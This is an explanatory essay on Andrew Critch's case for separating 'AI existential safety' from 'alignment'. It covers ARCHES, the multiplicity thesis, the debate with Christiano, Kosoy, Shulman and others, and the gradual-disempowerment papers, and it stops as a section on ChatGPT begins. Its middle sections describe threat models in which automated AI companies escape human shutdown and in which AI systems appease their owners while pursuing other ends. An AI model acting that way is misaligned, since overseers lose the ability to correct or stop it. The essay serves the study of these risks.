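# Andrew Critch's case for saying "AI existential safety" instead of "alignment"

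## What did Critch propose, and what do the terms mean?

AI existential safety is the goal of keeping artificial intelligence from causing human extinction or harm of similar moral weight. Many researchers working towards it call their field "AI safety" or "AI alignment". In 2020 the mathematician Andrew Critch argued that both names have other meanings. AI safety also covers much smaller dangers, such as a self-driving car hitting a wall. Alignment, in the technical sense that Critch preferred, means getting an AI system to do what some person or institution wants. He asked his colleagues to keep both words for those meanings and to call the prevention of extinction "AI existential safety", or "x-safety" for short.

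Critch was disagreeing with people in his own field. He earned his doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley and cofounded the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. He was also a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to study the danger of AI that humans can't control. By 2020 he was a research scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

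Critch made the case in two texts. The first was a long report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which he wrote with David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the Mila institute in Montreal. CHAI announced it on 30 May 2020. The second was a post he wrote alone, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which appeared on 19 November 2020 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. His choice of words rested on the claim that progress on alignment research may do little for humanity's survival.

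### What ARCHES separated

Critch and Krueger opened ARCHES by saying that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at any length. They thought this was partly because most work relevant to extinction is also relevant to smaller problems, and researchers explain their work in terms of the smaller problems because those are concrete. They examined twenty-nine research directions without trying to rank them or to show that extinction is likely. For each direction, they described a scenario in which the work might help, some existing research to build on, and the harm that could follow if people used the results carelessly.

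Critch and Krueger first distinguished safety from existential safety. They held that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten the human species, though they could kill individuals on the road. A solution to that kind of problem may also work for stronger systems, or it may fail there and leave its users falsely confident. They also thought that problems such as algorithmic fairness and accountability, which few people would call safety problems, could become matters of survival once AI acts on a global scale, much as a badly governed human institution can endanger the public.

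Critch and Krueger considered only human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term "existential risk", applies it to anything that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth, so his definition also covers a civilisation that survives but stagnates for ever. Critch and Krueger left such futures out because people can argue endlessly over which ones are bad enough to count, whereas extinction is fairly concrete and nearly everyone wants to avoid it. A miserable but inhabited future also does not obviously count as "existential". They declined to say whether humanity would be extinct if digital copies of human minds outlived the last biological human.

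The report is organised around delegation rather than alignment. In delegation, humans want something done and hand the task to one or more AI systems. The report labels each case by the number of human stakeholders, then the number of AI systems. Single/single delegation has one stakeholder and one system, single/multi has one stakeholder and several systems, multi/single has several stakeholders and one system, and multi/multi has several of each. A company or government can count as a single stakeholder if it is united enough to resemble one person in its dealings with the system.

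The reason for the new word was that "alignment" becomes less clear as the number of people and machines grows. With one person and one machine, the meaning of "aligned" is fairly clear. With a thousand machines serving a thousand owners, it could mean that each machine suits its own owner or that all the machines together suit all the owners, which are very different conditions.

In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger still defined alignment broadly, as behaving well by the values of some other entity, which may be a person, an institution "or humanity as a whole". They called an AI system "prepotent" if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of humans could then stop it. A prepotent system was misaligned if humans could not survive its deployment. So for prepotent systems, being aligned meant the same as leaving the species alive. A clear distinction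 between alignment and existential safety came only in November.

### Why the wording mattered

Between the two texts, on 16 September 2020, Critch appeared on a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. According to the transcript in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), a blog post prompted by the episode, he recalled that people worried about extinction had used "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it. He was not sure this had been a mistake. Before 2018, he said, it was hard to talk about bad outcomes from AI at all, and making talk of safety normal had been a huge accomplishment. But by 2020 the euphemism was causing trouble. Critch had often heard people say that navigation for self-driving cars is "not really AI safety", which baffles anyone who takes the term literally.

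He also said on the podcast that "safety" usually concerns acute risks, where something happens at a particular place and time and somebody tries to stop it. In his view, humanity could also be harmed gradually, over years, as many parties with different aims interfere with one another, and the principles that prevent this are usually called ethics. He sees existential safety as partly a matter of safety in this usual sense and partly a matter of ethics.

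Critch and Krueger treated poor discussion as a safety problem in its own right. In ARCHES, they listed "discourse impairment" as one of four social conditions that make the deployment of unsurvivable AI more likely, along with unsafe development races, the economic displacement of humans, and human enfeeblement through reliance on machines. They reasoned that people who cannot discuss a danger properly will judge it badly, both collectively and individually. Discussion could suffer if people grew tired of false alarms, or if the subject became partisan, as climate change has. Researchers might also stop sharing their work for fear of spreading dangerous knowledge, and the association with science fiction might keep people from taking the subject seriously.

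Muddled terminology would be a natural addition to that list. Critch came close to adding it on his web page for *ARCHES* (2020), where he hoped the report would help to establish AI existential safety as a "less-ambiguously-defined area of positive interest". His evidence that the muddle did harm was anecdotal, consisting of overheard remarks and the habits of a few blogs. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* adds another anecdote. Until hearing the episode, its writer had assumed, without examining the assumption, that solving alignment would prevent an AI catastrophe.

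### The definitions of November 2020

In the November post Critch defined five terms.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI existential safety | Keeping AI technology from posing risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance" |
| AI safety | Getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, from car crashes to extinction |
| AI ethics | The principles that AI developers and AI systems ought to follow |
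| AI governance | Identifying norms for AI developers and AI systems, and enforcing them |
| AI alignment | Getting an AI system to do, or to try to do, what a person or institution wants |

The definition of alignment covers both intent alignment, where a system tries to do what its user wants, and impact alignment, where it succeeds. A booking system that tries to fulfil the right request but misreads the timetable and puts its user on the wrong train has intent alignment but not impact alignment. Ethics and governance overlap a good deal, but Critch complained that ethics debates tend to drift towards edge cases on which people disagree, while governance puts more effort into enforcing what people already agree on.

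His definition of existential safety is wider than the one in ARCHES, as he acknowledged, and close to Bostrom's usage. The wider definition reopens the argument over which futures are as bad as extinction, which Critch and Krueger had deliberately kept out of ARCHES. It also fits poorly with the terms Critch himself preferred. In the comments beneath the post, he told Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, that given the chance he would reserve "existential risk" for risks to humanity's existence and call the larger class "existential-level risk". The meaning of "existential safety" in Critch's 2020 writing therefore depends on the month he wrote it.

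Critch used "alignment" in a narrow sense. He knew of a looser one, in which AI alignment means ensuring that people develop and use AI in ways that broadly fit human values, and he guessed that the Alignment Forum might be named after it. He thought this objective was important and needed a name, and he suggested "civilizational alignment", among others. But he chose not to use "alignment" alone for it, for two reasons. First, AI researchers had already gravitated to the narrow meaning, which also matches the everyday use of the word. Second, governance, at least in democracies, is already the attempt to bring AI into line with widely shared values, so "humanitarian AI governance" would be clearer.

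Critch appealed to established usage, tracing the narrow sense of "alignment" through a 2002 conference paper by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter, a 2014 research agenda by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, and a 2018 post by Christiano. Half a year earlier, he and Krueger had cited the same 2014 agenda in support of the broad definition. He explained that Soares and Fallenstein hoped to serve all of humanity, but that nearly all the technical problems they posed were about impact alignment. This reading of the agenda is fair, but citing one document for both senses weakens his appeal to established usage, since it suggests that usage was still loose in 2020.

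In the post, Critch graded ten research areas, and his grades show most clearly how much alignment and existential safety differ. Preference learning trains an AI system to infer what people want from their choices, ratings or corrections, so it is alignment work almost by definition. Critch gave it one point out of ten for helpfulness to existential safety. He expected companies to use it mainly to model their customers just well enough to make products that people want and advertisements that they click on. He also gave one point to out-of-distribution robustness, which is an AI system's reliability in conditions that differ from those of its training.

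Critch gave an eight to interpretability research, which makes the reasoning of AI systems understandable to humans, though he calls his grades "entirely subjective". The field appealed to him partly because rival nations may find it easier to agree on treaties about AI if they can see into one another's systems. Such a treaty could protect everybody without making any system better at serving its user. A field can also serve both existential safety and alignment. Interpretability is useful for alignment in the ordinary sense because it helps developers avoid misjudging the systems they build.

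Critch wanted the distinction to change what researchers work on. He wanted them to anticipate "governance demands", meaning social or political pressure for AI to produce or avoid some effect on society, such as pressure for fair algorithms. A company can dismiss such a demand as technically impossible, and that excuse is more convincing when a solution is ten years of research away than when it is one year away. Computer scientists who publish honest partial solutions early make the demand harder to refuse. Critch thought this was the most important thing a computer scientist could do for existential safety, but someone whose goal was alignment would have no particular reason to attempt it.

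### Seven reasons for keeping the words apart

Critch stressed that his argument was about how different these goals are, not how important they are. He compared them to knives and forks, which both matter at dinner but cannot replace each other.

Critch gave three reasons against using "safety" to mean "existential safety". He argued that the usage would not last as safety research became more popular. He also thought that existential safety deserves direct attention, not just attention by way of topics like self-driving cars, and that safety in general deserves attention too, as a principle broad enough for people to form alliances around. He conceded that existential safety is literally a special case of safety and that a shared label may help build a coalition, but he objected to declaring that "AI safety" will or should always mean existential safety. In a later forum comment, he described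 "AI x-safety" as his replacement for "(long-term) AI safety".

Against using "alignment" for "existential safety" he had four:

1. The double use will not last, and it will offend two groups of people, since those who care most about extinction and those who care most about alignment each think that their own subject is obviously the one under discussion.
2. Alignment is a cluster of well-defined technical problems that are worth solving for many reasons, and it should have a name with no hidden reference to extinction.
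3. Existential safety is also a problem that researchers can define technically, and its name should carry no hidden reference to doing as the user asks.
4. Alignment does not help existential safety automatically. Society has to steer it to that end, and people who use one word for both will be slower to notice when a solution to alignment creates a new danger.

Most of this is about communication, and a reader can accept it while still believing that alignment research is the best way to prevent extinction. Christiano took roughly this position in a comment on the post. He strongly agreed with having separate terms and generally liked the definitions, but he disputed Critch's low opinion of alignment research.

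Whether alignment helps humanity survive is an empirical question that terminology can't settle. Critch said about half of his motivation for writing the post was the concern that progress in alignment, which researchers usually study with one human and one AI system, would not be enough to keep humanity safe.

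## Would AI that does what its users want keep humanity safe?

Critch thought that humanity could die out even if researchers solved alignment and every AI system on the market did what its owner wanted. He thought the danger would come from many people using many such systems at once, with nobody in charge of the overall effect.

### How one system becomes many

In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger accepted that single/single delegation is a natural place for research to start. Getting a machine to do what even one person wants is still hard, and an AI system that wiped out humanity would clearly not be doing what humans want. But they did not expect a powerful system with one owner to stay that way for long. They gave four reasons:

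1. Outsiders will want to own the system, or at least share control of it, because it could have such large effects.
2. Its creators may disagree about how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never discussed the matter.
3. The creators can make money by copying the system and selling the copies.
4. Rival research groups will see what the system can do and will have commercial and intellectual reasons to build their own.

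An AI system gains stakeholders when outsiders take an interest in it or its creators quarrel, and more systems appear when others buy or imitate it. Critch and Krueger's "multiplicity thesis" is that soon after one stakeholder can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will probably be incentives for others to share control of it or reproduce it. The thesis alone is no cause for alarm, since people share and copy plenty of technologies safely. It is harder to tell whether they need to prepare before powerful AI is shared and copied.

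Optimists think that people with powerful single/single systems will coordinate by ordinary, non-technical means. They can point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which banned the production of CFCs only fourteen years after scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. Another example is the Internet Engineering Task Force, a community that maintains internet protocols such as TCP/IP without a formal hierarchy.

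Pessimists can cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms run by competing firms caused one of the most dramatic events in the history of financial markets. They can also cite the First World War, when military tactics lagged far behind the machine gun and mustard gas.

Critch and Krueger added a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of all humans can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly. But if the industries that sped up most were polluting ones, they could ruin the environment very quickly, and the upheaval might tempt people to seize power by force. The example is a good test of whether alignment is enough to keep humanity safe. There is no alignment problem in it, since each of the fast thinkers pursues their own wishes perfectly well, but the result could still be a disaster.

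A few historical cases on each side can't show which outcome is more likely. Critch and Krueger took a precautionary view rather than trying to predict the outcome, because they thought pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent what they fear. They considered it wise to work out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the solutions.

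### A million operations

In the November post, Critch quantified the problem of scale by asking readers to imagine an AI-related operation happening a million times. The operation could be a person handing a task to an AI system, a company deploying one in a new setting, or an hour passing in which AI has more control over the state of the Earth than humans do.

To be just 55% sure that none of the million operations leads to extinction, one has to be about 99.99994% sure of each. If *p* is the chance that a single operation is safe, then *p* multiplied by itself a million times must equal 0.55, which makes *p* about 0.9999994. Slightly lower standards give much worse results. If each operation were 99.9999% safe, the chance of getting through all of them would be about 37%, and at 99.99% it would be practically zero. For harms that accumulate, such as pollution, the sum is a simple division: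 a limit of 100 units of damage leaves 0.0001 units for each operation. (Critch wrote 0.00001, apparently by mistake.)

The calculation needs qualifying because copies of one system tend to succeed or fail together. A long run of safe operations is therefore evidence about the next one, and the doubt need not be spread evenly over the million operations. Most tasks people give to AI also could not cause extinction. Still, the calculation shows why a technique that works nearly every time may not be good enough for a whole civilisation. The calculation also applies to aligned systems, since an operation can go exactly as its user wished and harm everybody else.

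### The "alignment revolution"

Critch expected developers of well-aligned, powerful AI to face strong pressure to sell it. Sales would bring in money and information about users, and the public and political leaders would resent a company that kept such abilities to itself. He therefore thought these systems would spread widely, in what he called the "alignment revolution", though he admitted he might be wrong.

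In Critch's account, the revolution would make society far more complicated, and events would move too fast for people to keep track of important international developments. People would then lose the ability to hold the world economy accountable for keeping them alive and happy. Other algorithms would have to do the monitoring, and an "algorithmic government" would govern an "algorithmic society". Humans could in principle agree to slow down, but Critch doubted that existing law was ready to manage such an economy. He still thought existing law was much better than what many computer scientists would replace it with.

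Critch wanted researchers to prepare by working on computational social choice, the study of algorithms for making group decisions. He thought leaving the work to future AI systems was a "terrible idea", because people who had not studied the questions could not tell whether the systems' answers were reasonable.

Christiano was not persuaded, and replied in the comments on Critch's post that firms and governments can use aligned AI just as individuals can. He argued that AI systems representing individual people can take part in markets and democracies, and can help people negotiate and draft agreements. If society becomes hard to follow, people can use AI to understand and influence it, and making sure that this AI represents them properly is also an alignment problem. Christiano agreed that the law might not keep up, but his remedy was to improve institutions directly and to make AI better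 at the tasks that help guide society. He doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do either.

Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency does not make society healthier and may hasten its destruction. He wanted AI systems to fit into society as well as serve their users. For that, outsiders must be able to see what a system is doing and that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise, people will fight over it. He conceded that a very well-aligned system might redesign itself along these lines for its users' sake, but he did not want to count on it. He also said that the largest share of the existential risk he foresaw came from sources other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

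Christiano had shown that institutions would have good tools, but not that they would use them in time. Critch's post had not explained how a world of obedient machines would kill everyone. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, tried to find out what the choice between the two views depends on. She distinguished "atomic" alignment, of one system with one user, from "social" alignment, of all AI systems collectively with society as a whole. Three outcomes are possible, depending on which kind of alignment keeps pace with AI's abilities.

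| Outcome | Atomic alignment keeps up? | Social alignment keeps up? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | The future contains almost nothing of value to humans |
| B | Yes | No | A minority gains absolute power and abuses it, or factions go to war |
| C | Yes | Yes | A good future for everyone |

Kosoy thought the right priority depends on how difficult each kind of alignment is, how fast each will progress without extra effort, whether social alignment has to wait for some advance in atomic alignment, and how bad outcome B would be for people outside the elite. If companies will solve atomic alignment in time anyway, researchers should work on social alignment. If life under outcome B would be tolerable, preventing outcome A matters more. She doubted that social alignment should be the main focus and asked for more detailed arguments about these factors.

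Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, had earlier put the risk of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment at 10% if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing. He put it that low mainly because he thought companies already had strong incentives to prevent such a failure. Critch also thought these incentives were strong. In that case, Shah wrote, their main disagreement would be about whether ordinary governance could handle the remaining risks, which he was "a lot more optimistic" about.

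### A disaster that nobody chose

In March 2021, Critch answered Kosoy's request with *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to run its course no matter who carries out the steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Critch thought that some of these processes could end in extinction, and that aligning or shutting down a single AI system or company would not stop them.

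The main story, which he called the "Production Web", runs as follows:

1. Competing technology companies sell AI tools that recommend more profitable business decisions. Managers find that the tools can do nearly all of their work.
2. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so the pressure to automate reaches nearly every industry.
3. Highly automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities trade more and more with one another, until they need nothing from the rest of the economy.
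4. They sell people a wealth of goods at very low prices. They also switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators with no paper trail.
5. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Antitrust law is no help, because it looks for harm to consumers and the consumers are doing well.
6. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down.
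7. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In Critch's other versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate themselves to keep up, and humanity still dies out. Competitive pressure to produce drives every version. One response is to give each AI system a strong preference against human extinction. Another is to reduce the pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. Critch considered both valuable and "arguably necessary".

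Christiano objected that the systems in the story are plainly misaligned. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, trade and produce as fast as it could, but would then give the proceeds to its shareholders. Its automated chief executive would warn the board about where things were heading, and when food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories. Kosoy made much the same objection.

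Critch answered that the boards themselves would weaken the alignment. Meetings to check on the automated chief executive take time, so a board that wants to keep up with its rivals holds fewer of them. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano, however, considers it a central example of misalignment when a system keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants.

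Part of this dispute is about what "alignment" means. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree, so a board could trade some of it for speed, while Christiano counted the result as a failure of alignment. The narrow definition doesn't show which of them is right, because the board wanted both speed and the things it lost by choosing speed.

They also had a factual disagreement about how much it costs a company to keep caring about humans. Christiano thought the cost was so small that ruthless competitors would gain ground extremely slowly. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99% would lose about half their share of wealth while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. (Simple compounding gives a loss closer to a third, which helps his case.) Critch replied that small advantages would add up without ever being large enough to alarm a regulator.

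Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubted that governments would be so passive. He argued that a handful of major powers could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that everyone, including them, was about to die. He thought that reasonably effective alignment of individual systems would remove most of the risk. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance of extinction this century through a race in which rival cultures gradually give up control of their technology, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power. These were personal estimates, and the two did not arrive at a way to check them.

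### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument of the Production Web, a story about companies, to states and culture. Krueger, the co-author of ARCHES, was one of the paper's six authors. A version appeared at a leading machine-learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

Kulveit and colleagues began with two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on human work and thought. The authors thought this dependence was easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. People can buy coffee because many others work to supply it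 and because they can earn money by doing useful work themselves.

If AI does the work better and more cheaply, people lose much of this influence. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep representing its citizens. People also cannot easily use politics to protect their economic position, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion. People might stay wealthy while losing their say over the economy, or AI systems might outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues thought that this could end in extinction, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

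This is a better answer to Christiano than the one Critch gave beneath his post. Christiano had relied on firms and governments to put aligned AI to good use, but an AI system that faithfully serves a government offers little reassurance to citizens whom the government no longer needs. However, the argument is mostly reasoning about incentives. Labour's steady share of income shows that economies have needed people so far, but not how institutions would behave if economies stopped needing them.

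Kulveit and colleagues' use of "alignment" is also awkward for Critch's proposal. They used the word for how well any system, including a whole society, satisfies what humans want. By that definition, the danger that Critch had wanted to separate from alignment is a loss of alignment, and they described it that way.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 critique, accepts part of the case, agreeing that cultures have until now had to keep people economically productive and therefore alive, and that AI could remove that constraint. But it rates gradual disempowerment as about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or by a small group seizing power, and it suggests that handing decisions to aligned AI might be good. The critique consists of rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper it discusses, so the factor of ten is only a considered guess.

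Other readers asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to feed people. One of the paper's authors replied that even perfectly aligned personal representatives might fail to solve collective problems such as an arms race, but was not certain. The author thought the answer depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

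In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticised the paper on sociological grounds, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the driver of society and include only feedback that makes matters worse. But people act on what they expect to happen. When customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. People who expect AI to push them aside may likewise organise against it, which could stop or reverse the trend.

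That is not entirely reassuring, because Jedlička also thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues did ask whether people would notice the process and stop it, and gave reasons why they might not, so he is a little unfair to them. But they had no evidence that resistance would usually fail, and his historical comparisons don't show that it would usually succeed.

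### Did anyone think alignment was enough?

Another objection is that the argument targets a position nobody holds. It came up in 2025, when the researcher Stephen Casper wrote that alignment can be sufficient for safety only if no catastrophe arises from systemic effects and the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He compared AI with nuclear technology, which already does what its users want, whether they want to power cities or destroy them.

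Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied that practically every alignment researcher he could think of also regularly talks about governance and competitive races. He considered alignment necessary and saw no conflict between working on it and encouraging others to work on institutions. An earlier comment by Daniel Filan on Critch's 2020 post partly supports Byrnes. Filan described alignment solutions as "necessary, but not sufficient" for anyone who accepts the usual arguments about misaligned AI.

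Casper answered that he cared about what people do, and that much of the AI safety community acts as if alignment were enough. Byrnes pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had left technical alignment for governance, and that major funders and career advisers support both kinds of work. He said it would be circular to judge the community by its alignment specialists alone. Casper replied that he was mainly addressing the leading AI companies and their allies. He thought their focus on alignment was out of proportion to its usefulness.

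The complaint applies less to Critch than to Casper, because Critch had never claimed that his colleagues thought alignment was sufficient. He wrote in 2020 that many of them, himself included, saw it as a step towards existential safety. But he recalled that most researchers who make AI more capable also see their work as a step towards safe and useful products, yet had been slow to think about safety.

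## Does alignment research make AI safer, or mainly bring deployment forward?

Besides worrying about the trouble that many obedient systems might cause together, Critch thought alignment research would do little to make powerful systems safer. Companies want AI that does what its users ask because they can sell it, so he expected them to use the research to release such systems sooner. Christiano disagreed, and their exchange focused on how a company decides that a system is ready for release.

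### Who will use the results?

When Critch scored the ten research areas in his November post, he asked what services each area would make possible and whether those services would help humanity survive, without assuming that the people using the results would care about extinction. He scored educational value separately because a field can teach a researcher to think about extinction even if companies mostly use its results to sell software. His neglect scores compare a field's technical progress with the progress he thought necessary, regardless of how fashionable the field was. All scores are out of ten.

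| Research area | What researchers study | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Making an AI system's reasoning understandable to humans | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for what AI systems do | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 7 | 4 |
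| Fairness | Making automated decisions fair, by various definitions | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Keeping a system from doing unintended damage during a task | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | The mathematics of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several systems, by trial and error, to interact | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Preference learning | Inferring what people want | 1 | 4 | 1 |
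| Out-of-distribution robustness | Reliability in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Companies need the two fields at the bottom, because a product that fails outside the laboratory or doesn't do what its customers want won't sell. Critch therefore expected industry to fund both, and he predicted that neither would be short of progress by 2030.

Critch gave accountability research an eight because he hoped it would change how society treats technology companies. He compared them with drug companies, most of which are not allowed to knowingly develop a synthetic virus. Those with permission must follow standard safety procedures and admit outside auditors. In 2020 a technology company could develop any algorithm in a private laboratory, and no public rules governed how it handled the result. Critch hoped that researchers' dislike of opaque AI systems would extend to opaque AI companies.

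Interpretability does worse on Critch's test than his score of eight suggests, because companies can profit from it too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, points out that the law requires lenders to explain their mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque systems out of that business. Interpretability research could remove that obstacle and bring deployment forward. Critch had expected poor interpretability to hold back many companies' products, and said he might lose enthusiasm for the field if commercial or military aims took it over. The high score depends on public uses, such as letting rival nations inspect one another's systems, and those uses may not come about.

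### Meeting demands before anyone makes them

The fields near the top of the table also help with governance demands, which Critch wanted researchers to anticipate ten to thirty years ahead. Early solutions make a demand legitimate, in his sense, because lawmakers and professional bodies can insist on something only if it looks feasible. Critch cited Twitter as a company that met such a demand, since he saw its civic integrity policy as a response to pressure from its employees and the public. He warned that if researchers exaggerated what their solutions could do, people would stop believing such claims.

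Koen Holtman, who had worked for a company that makes medical equipment, thought society could oversee AI companies without interpretability, fairness or accountability research. Before a medical device goes on sale, its maker must document every step of development and quality control, and a regulator can audit the records and keep the device off the market. Holtman thought governments could apply the same rules to powerful AI immediately, so he gave this research lower priority than Critch did.

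Critch's comparison with drug companies supports Holtman, since licences, procedures and audits need no advance in computer science. But a company's records tell an auditor how it built a system, and may not reveal what the system will do. In a newsletter post, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger calls this the assurance problem and suspects that it is much harder than alignment. Developers train AI by trial and error rather than writing its goals into a program, so they can't easily check which goals it has learned. Regulators could use paperwork to enforce rules on companies' conduct, but they would probably need the research as well to enforce rules on how AI systems behave.

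Filan objected that Critch wrote as though governance demands were generally good. Established companies sometimes capture their regulator and use it to keep out competitors, and people who know little about an activity sometimes regulate it badly. Filan still thought that giving more people a say over AI companies would probably help humanity survive, because nearly everyone wants to survive and outsiders may judge a company's technology with less bias. Critch disputed parts of the analysis but agreed that researchers should serve only demands that deserve it.

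### Critch's claim about alignment

In the post's section on preference learning, Critch called contributions to alignment "generally unhelpful to existential safety", arguing that they speed up the release of powerful AI and leave society less time to agree on treaties about its use. "Unhelpful" is a milder word than "harmful", and he told Christiano that he wasn't asking anyone to fear robustness research for hastening the arrival of powerful AI. He still recommended that people study both robustness and preference learning.

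Critch compared his worry to one he had in 2011, after a presentation by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng. He had concluded that deep learning would take off and that the world would need a great deal of alignment work to make it safe. Now he expected preference learning and alignment to take off in the 2020s and 2030s, creating a need for what he called "AI civility". Many alignment researchers thought it was too soon to consider this.

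Critch discussed two ways alignment might help humanity survive. People could use it as a metaphor for making AI's global effects compatible with human existence, though he thought the metaphor overlooked the interactions among many parties. Or they could use aligned systems to govern dangerous technology directly, which he considered close to taking over the world.

Christiano and Filan both thought Critch had missed a more direct benefit of alignment research, which is that it could help prevent developers from building highly competent systems that try to do things nobody wants. Filan argued that alignment is necessary because developers may fail to specify the right objective, or may specify it correctly and still end up with a system that pursues something else.

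Another commenter, Nisan, doubted that companies would supply enough alignment on their own. Nisan would have accepted Critch's claim if every product that passed a company's internal review and didn't bring immediate lawsuits were aligned well enough not to end the world. If some weren't, better alignment techniques might help the public insist that companies stop selling AI that does things no one wants. Nisan also thought some of the work Critch favoured might have to wait for alignment, because a system that helps two people draft a contract within limits set by a third must first be able to reliably do what one person asks.

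Shah showed how the fields Critch had rated lowest could help achieve Critch's main aim. Suppose the public demands that AI systems never trick people into thinking they are human. Researchers would work out which behaviour breaks the rule, then train the system to avoid it using people's comparisons and corrections. They would use robustness research to make sure the training holds in new situations. Many future demands will probably also be vague, and somebody will have to turn them into behaviour. Shah's example is a serious objection to a rating of one out of ten, unless companies would develop the same methods just as soon without help, as Critch thought they mostly would.

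### Two ways to decide on a launch

Christiano suspected that Critch was picturing companies that wait for a system to reach a fixed level of reliability and then release it. Critch confirmed this and said he thought reliability mattered so much in real launches that one could treat it as the only factor. On that view, robustness research brings the launch date forward but hardly changes how reliable the product is at release.

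Christiano thought companies weigh several qualities together, so a company might launch a product when the sum of its reliability and speed is high enough. Extra research on reliability would then make the product more reliable, though perhaps slower.

Suppose a system's reliability starts at 50 points and rises by 10 a year, or by 15 with extra research. Its capability, which stands for everything else customers want, also starts at 50 and rises by 10 a year with or without that research.

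| The company launches when... | Launch without extra research | Launch with it | Reliability at launch without it | Reliability at launch with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reliability reaches 90 | Year 4 | Year 2.7 | 90 | 90 |
| reliability plus capability reaches 150 | Year 2.5 | Year 2 | 75 | 80 |
| three times reliability plus capability reaches 300 | Year 2.5 | Year 1.8 | 75 | 77 |

Extra research brings the launch forward under every rule. Under Critch's rule, in the first row, society loses sixteen months of preparation and gets nothing in return. Under Christiano's, in the second, it loses six months and gets a product that is five points more reliable. The third rule is a compromise that counts reliability three times as heavily as capability. Under it, the launch comes eight months sooner and the product is about two points more reliable. Critch and Christiano therefore disagreed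 about degree. The more heavily companies weigh reliability, the closer the result comes to what Critch described.

The example doesn't specify how much reliability humanity needs to survive. If 90 points are enough, the company in Critch's version launches a safe product whenever it reaches 90. If humanity needs 99, the research puts an unsafe product on the market sooner, and the extra five points in Christiano's version may not be enough either.

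In 2023 Krueger argued that a moderate improvement in alignment might mainly increase the demand for AI, even if perfect alignment would make humanity much safer. He developed the idea in a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, and called it the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to sell before anyone has good reason to trust it. The developer keeps the profit while all of humanity bears the risk, so somebody may accept a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in return for a billion dollars. Krueger didn't estimate how wide the ditch is. The value of alignment research depends heavily on its width, since researchers who could cross it quickly would have good reason to try.

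### The case of ChatGPT

Human-feedback training is a real-world test case, because it is a form of preference learning and companies adopted it soon after Critch's post. People compare or rate a system's answers, and developers train the system to give the kind of answers people prefer. Critch's reading list for preference learning included an early paper on the method by Christiano and colleagues (2017).

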